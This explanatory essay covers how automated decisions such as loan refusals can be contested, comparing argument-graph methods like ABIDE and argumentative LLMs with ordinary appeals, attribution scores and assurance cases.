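A loan applicant who has a legal right to contest a refusal still needs grounds for a challenge and someone with the power to change the result. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that AI systems should be able to take part in such disputes, and that argument graphs are ideally suited to this. Three of ABIDE's four developers co-wrote the paper.

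### An argument graph or a human appeal

Leofante and colleagues set out four requirements for contesting an automated decision. The system must explain its decisions, and the person who objects must have grounds, such as evidence of a mistake. The two sides need a way to exchange explanations and objections. The system must also be able to correct any problem that a successful challenge reveals, which they call redress.

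One example is a program that gives loans to people in continuous employment and refuses everyone else. It counts people as continuously employed if they have a job and have never taken a career break. A refused applicant could contest the result with evidence that her employer asked her to take a break for training. She could also contest the reasoning by objecting that the program treats parental leave as a gap in employment, but she would need to see the rule to do so. A regulator could contest the whole model because its definition of continuous employment allows no exceptions, and redress would then mean adding some.

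The paper does not fully justify the word "needs" in its title. It cites separate pieces of research that use argument graphs for explanation, interaction and redress, but acknowledges that combining them into a working system will take considerable engineering and that other logical methods could help.

A lender could meet all four requirements with an ordinary appeal. A letter explains the refusal, the applicant replies with evidence, and a staff member reconsiders the case and can approve the loan. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a sound appeal should give the applicant a prompt, impartial review and an explanation of the outcome. The company's reviewers should be separate from the people whose decisions they review, and the applicant should be able to take the case to an outside body, such as an ombudsman or regulator.

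Ordinary appeals can reverse many decisions. Private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* uses newer data and gives lower success rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47% for managed care under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. These figures are not specific to automated refusals.

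On the 2024 figures, appeals wholly or partly reversed about 9% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the other refusals an appeal would have reversed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. This system's main weakness seems to be that so few people use it. An argument graph could help by showing people that they have grounds to appeal, but a clearer letter could do the same.

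With an argument graph, a program can treat the same objection from two applicants in the same way, and a regulator can later rerun the calculation from the record. But a person must still decide whether a payslip is genuine or whether parental leave ought to count. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that Algocate, an earlier system that generates evidence for and against a decision from stated norms, requires a complete logical statement of those norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. Few lenders could supply either. Argument graphs therefore look more useful as a tool for human reviewers than as a replacement for them.

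Neither kind of appeal corrects the scoring model by itself. If a reviewer approves one woman's loan, the model stays the same for the next applicant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends regular reviews of problems that recur in appeals, and public statements on how appeals have changed the organisation's policies.

### Grounds for a review and grounds for a reversal

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. An ABIDE finding usually meets only the lower standard. In the worked example with 100 neighbours, the lender approved 10 of 20 women and 90% of the men. At the men's rate, it would have approved 18 women, eight more than it did. The woman under review is one of the ten it refused, so if nothing else distinguishes them, she had an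 eight-in-ten chance of being among those eight. That is a good reason to review her file, but it doesn't show that she should have got the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar limit for several common ways of explaining a classifier. Suppose an explanation conflicts with common sense, for example by showing that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. Even if common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the classifier makes an error somewhere among people similar to the applicant. Its decision about the applicant may still be correct.

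They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The file may contain wrong information about the person, and correcting it would change the decision. The person may have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a student's early drafts in a cheating case. Or equally good models may disagree about the person. Suppose a lender could have chosen any of 20 models that fit its data equally well, and eight of them would approve an applicant while 12 would refuse her. If she deserves the loan, 12 models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, eight are. A model chosen at random from the 20 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong in her case.

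All three kinds of evidence measure the lender against its own principles, so they would not expose a principle that is itself discriminatory. Huang and Grote still treat discrimination as grounds for a challenge. In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji, but it would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer might report only the first fact, perhaps because it involves the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to use the second fact anyway, and that applicants should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions.

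A limited number of questions won't cover every combination of protected attributes. Testing every combination of the nine on the British list would take 511 queries (2⁹ − 1), even if each attribute could change in only one way. ABIDE and IRB could help an applicant decide what to ask first. For example, a finding about women would be a reason to start with sex.

### A finding as a debate

Ayoobi and colleagues propose presenting ABIDE's graph as a debate so that the person or company that receives a finding can question it. One side asserts that there is a bias and the other doubts it. The debate can be between two programs, between a program and a person, or within one program that takes both sides. Each reply comes from part of the graph.

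In the refused woman's case, an auditor could assert that the lender is biased against women. If the lender's manager asked why, the auditor would answer that the lender approved 90% of the men and 50% of the women among the 100 most similar applicants. The manager might point out that half of these women got their loans. The auditor would agree, and reply that the graph already includes this as an attack of 0.5, against support of 0.9.

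The manager then cites the ten nearest applicants, among whom the women did better than the men. The auditor replies that ten people are too few, and that this alone removes the evidence in the lender's favour. The manager then objects that only a fifth of the 100 applicants were women. The auditor accepts this, which lowers the strength of the finding from 0.40 to 0.26 under DF-QuAD.

The debate is faithful to the finding because the reasons the two sides give are the ones that produced the result. The final 0.26 is calculated from the numbers they cite. In a free debate between language models, the judge may respond to an argument's style, and an observer can't tell from the transcript whether that happened. In ABIDE, the manager can remove an argument, recalculate, and see exactly how the result changes.

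The wording of a reply can mislead even if its numbers are right. In the published example, about a COMPAS defendant, someone objects that some of the African-Americans among the 100 similar people did get parole. The program's reply is that these are "very few individuals", based on a score of 0.5 against 0.91. But 0.5 is a success rate, so it doesn't show how many African-Americans got parole. A system that generates replies should include the counts.

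The debate also does not show how the lender's classifier reached its decision, because ABIDE uses only records and decisions. If the classifier refused the woman because of a career break, the debate would not reveal it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no method that explains a model after the fact can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. An auditor should present the debate as an explanation of why ABIDE reported bias, not of why the lender refused the loan.

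The manager might also want to make a point that the graph does not contain, for example that more of the women had missed payments. Ayoobi and colleagues leave adding such arguments to future work. But someone would have to give the new argument a score. If it attacks the claim that women are disadvantaged among the 100 with a score of 0.3, the strength of the finding falls from 0.26 to 0.15. Any score above about 0.72 reduces it to 0. The manager and the auditor would probably disagree about the score, and ABIDE has no rule for resolving their disagreement. If the lender has records of missed payments, it would be better to add them to the file and compare the approval rates again.

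### Which argument mattered most?

Someone who wants to dispute a finding efficiently needs to know which argument to attack. Yin and colleagues describe three ways to measure how much an argument contributes to another argument's strength:

- The removal score is the change in strength that the argument causes, compared with a graph without it.
- The gradient score is the rate at which the strength changes when the argument's base score changes slightly.
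- The Shapley score is the average effect of adding the argument, taken over every order in which one could add all the arguments.

Among the 100 nearest applicants, the claim that women are disadvantaged had a strength of 0.261 under DF-QuAD. Removing the men's success rate leaves the claim with no support and a strength of 0, so that rate's removal score is 0.261 − 0 = 0.261. Removing the women's success rate raises the strength to (1 − 0.278) − (1 − 0.9) = 0.622, so its removal score is 0.261 − 0.622 = −0.361. The table shows all three measures.

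| Argument | Base score | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men succeed here | 0.900 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Women succeed here | 0.500 | −0.36 | −0.72 | −0.20 |
| Too few women (diversity objection) | 0.278 | −0.14 | −0.50 | −0.09 |

The measures differ on which argument matters most because they quantify different things. The women's success rate has the largest removal score, while the men's has the largest gradient and Shapley scores. Under DF-QuAD, deleting an argument has the same effect as setting its score to 0, so removing the women's success rate amounts to assuming that the lender approved none of the 20 women, which nobody in the dispute believes. Removing the diversity objection makes more sense, because an auditor could withdraw it.

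The gradient is useful in disputes over a small correction. If the lender showed that it had approved 11 of the women rather than 10, their success rate would rise by 0.05 and the finding would weaken by about 0.05 × 0.72, or 0.036. The Shapley scores add up to the claim's full strength of 0.26, so they are useful in a report that divides the result among its causes.

The choice of question matters too. Yin and colleagues tested this on a classifier they had deliberately biased. They took COMPAS records labelled low, medium or high risk and raised the labels of about 70% of the African-Americans in each of the two lower categories by one level. They left the labels of Caucasians unchanged and trained a small neural network on the result. They then represented the network itself as a QBAF, with a node for each neuron, so here the scores do describe how the classifier works.

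For one African-American person whom the network rated medium-risk, race had the smallest gradient score of all eight inputs in explaining why the rating was medium, but the largest in explaining why it was medium rather than low. This is probably because race moves people both from low to medium and from medium to high, so its two effects on the medium rating nearly cancel out.

Yin and colleagues then looked at 141 people whose rating would change from medium to low if only their race changed. The average rank of race among the eight inputs rose from 5.16 for the simple question to 2.62 for the comparison, a clear improvement. But an average of 2.62 means that another input ranked first for at least 23% of these people, even though changing race alone would change their rating. Changing race in the record and running the network again is still the more reliable test.

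### When a language model writes the arguments

Every ABIDE graph contains the same few kinds of argument. A language model could add others, such as a possible reason for the gap that nobody had considered. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models and formal argumentation make up for each other's weaknesses. Formal argumentation produces reasoning that people can verify, but experts have to prepare the information for each new field. Language models can work from ordinary text, but their reasoning is hard to evaluate.

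In argumentative LLMs, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score, and a gradual semantics then calculates the claim's strength. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website that does this for yes-or-no questions. The website displays the arguments, lets users contest mistakes in them, and can draw on outside sources that the user trusts. According to *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), earlier systems of this kind let people contest only the result for a single case. The paper proposes a way to contest the model as a whole and tests it on tasks including treatment recommendations for a type of brain tumour.

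The calculation is as faithful as before, but a reviewer has more to check. ABIDE calculates its success rates from counts of real decisions, whereas a language model can write "women in this group have less stable jobs" without using the lender's records, so someone has to compare each factual claim with those records. The base scores also need checking, because a score of 0.7 from a language model isn't based on a count.

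Repetition is a less obvious problem, because DF-QuAD treats repeated arguments as independent, just as it does overlapping neighbourhoods. If a model supports an unattacked claim with two versions of the same point, each with a strength of 0.4, the second version raises the claim's strength from 0.4 to 0.64. A user who successfully contests one version leaves the other in place. The reviewer should therefore merge duplicates before calculating strengths, and should also ask which arguments are missing, since the model may have no information about a lender's reasons or an applicant's circumstances.

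### From single findings to a whole system

A finding about one woman's neighbourhood is not enough to decide whether the lender should keep using its scoring system. An assurance case is a structured argument about this kind of question. Engineers have long used similar arguments to show that railways and nuclear plants are safe enough to operate.

The main claim of an assurance case names the system, its use and the standard it must meet. Narrower claims support the main one, and evidence supports the narrower claims. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. The people responsible for the case must answer each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the doubt that remains.

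Suppose the lender's main claim is that its system treats women and men fairly enough to decide car loans of up to €20,000. Part of the case might look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men with similar records get similar decisions | ABIDE's results for 1,000 applicants | A cluster of findings against women in temporary jobs |
| The model does not use sex | Changing only the recorded sex never changed a decision | Career breaks act as a proxy for sex |
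| Any remaining gap has a good justification | A comparison of default rates under different rules | Another rule limits defaults equally well with a smaller gap |
| People can get mistakes corrected | Appeal records | Few refused applicants appeal |

ABIDE's findings are mainly relevant to the first claim. A single finding would be a reason to investigate. The lender could answer the defeater by showing that missed payments explained the gap. If the findings persisted, the lender would have to fix the model or restrict its use, for example by sending all applications from people in temporary jobs to a member of staff.

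ABIDE can miss a bias, so finding none is weaker evidence than it appears. The lender could measure how often this happens by planting biases of different sizes in copies of its model and recording how many ABIDE detects. Without such a test, anyone told that ABIDE found nothing can reasonably object that it may have missed a bias.

A lender can still write a one-sided case in this format. It helps if someone outside the company proposes the defeaters and the lender decides what counts as "fair enough" before seeing the results.

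### What is known about the users

None of the papers on IRB, ABIDE and contrastive explanations reports a user study, so the only guidance comes from research on related questions.

The closest study is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which examined parole decisions with 48 participants recruited online. Each participant made decisions without help, with an AI system's help, and with an AI system that also gave explanations based on definitions of fairness. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour one condition. As the title indicates, the explanations made decisions fairer. But the participants were deciding about other people, and someone who contests a refusal has a different task and usually less information.

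Other research concerns what people consider fair. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies showing that being able to contest a decision can affect how fair people think an AI system is. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that human oversight alone may not be enough to make a system seem fairer. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that applicants value an independent bias audit less than an appeal or a human decision-maker, because an audit does not review their own case. A lender that publishes ABIDE's results but offers no appeal might therefore do little to satisfy the people it refuses.

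People may also differ in how well they can use an explanation. Popoola and Sheppard use the term *epistemic fairness* to mean that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and they report that no existing measure captures this. An applicant with a lawyer or a statistics degree could find a debate about success rates and base scores much easier to follow. Researchers could test this by giving refused applicants from different groups the same finding as a graph, a debate or a plain letter, and counting how many appeal successfully.
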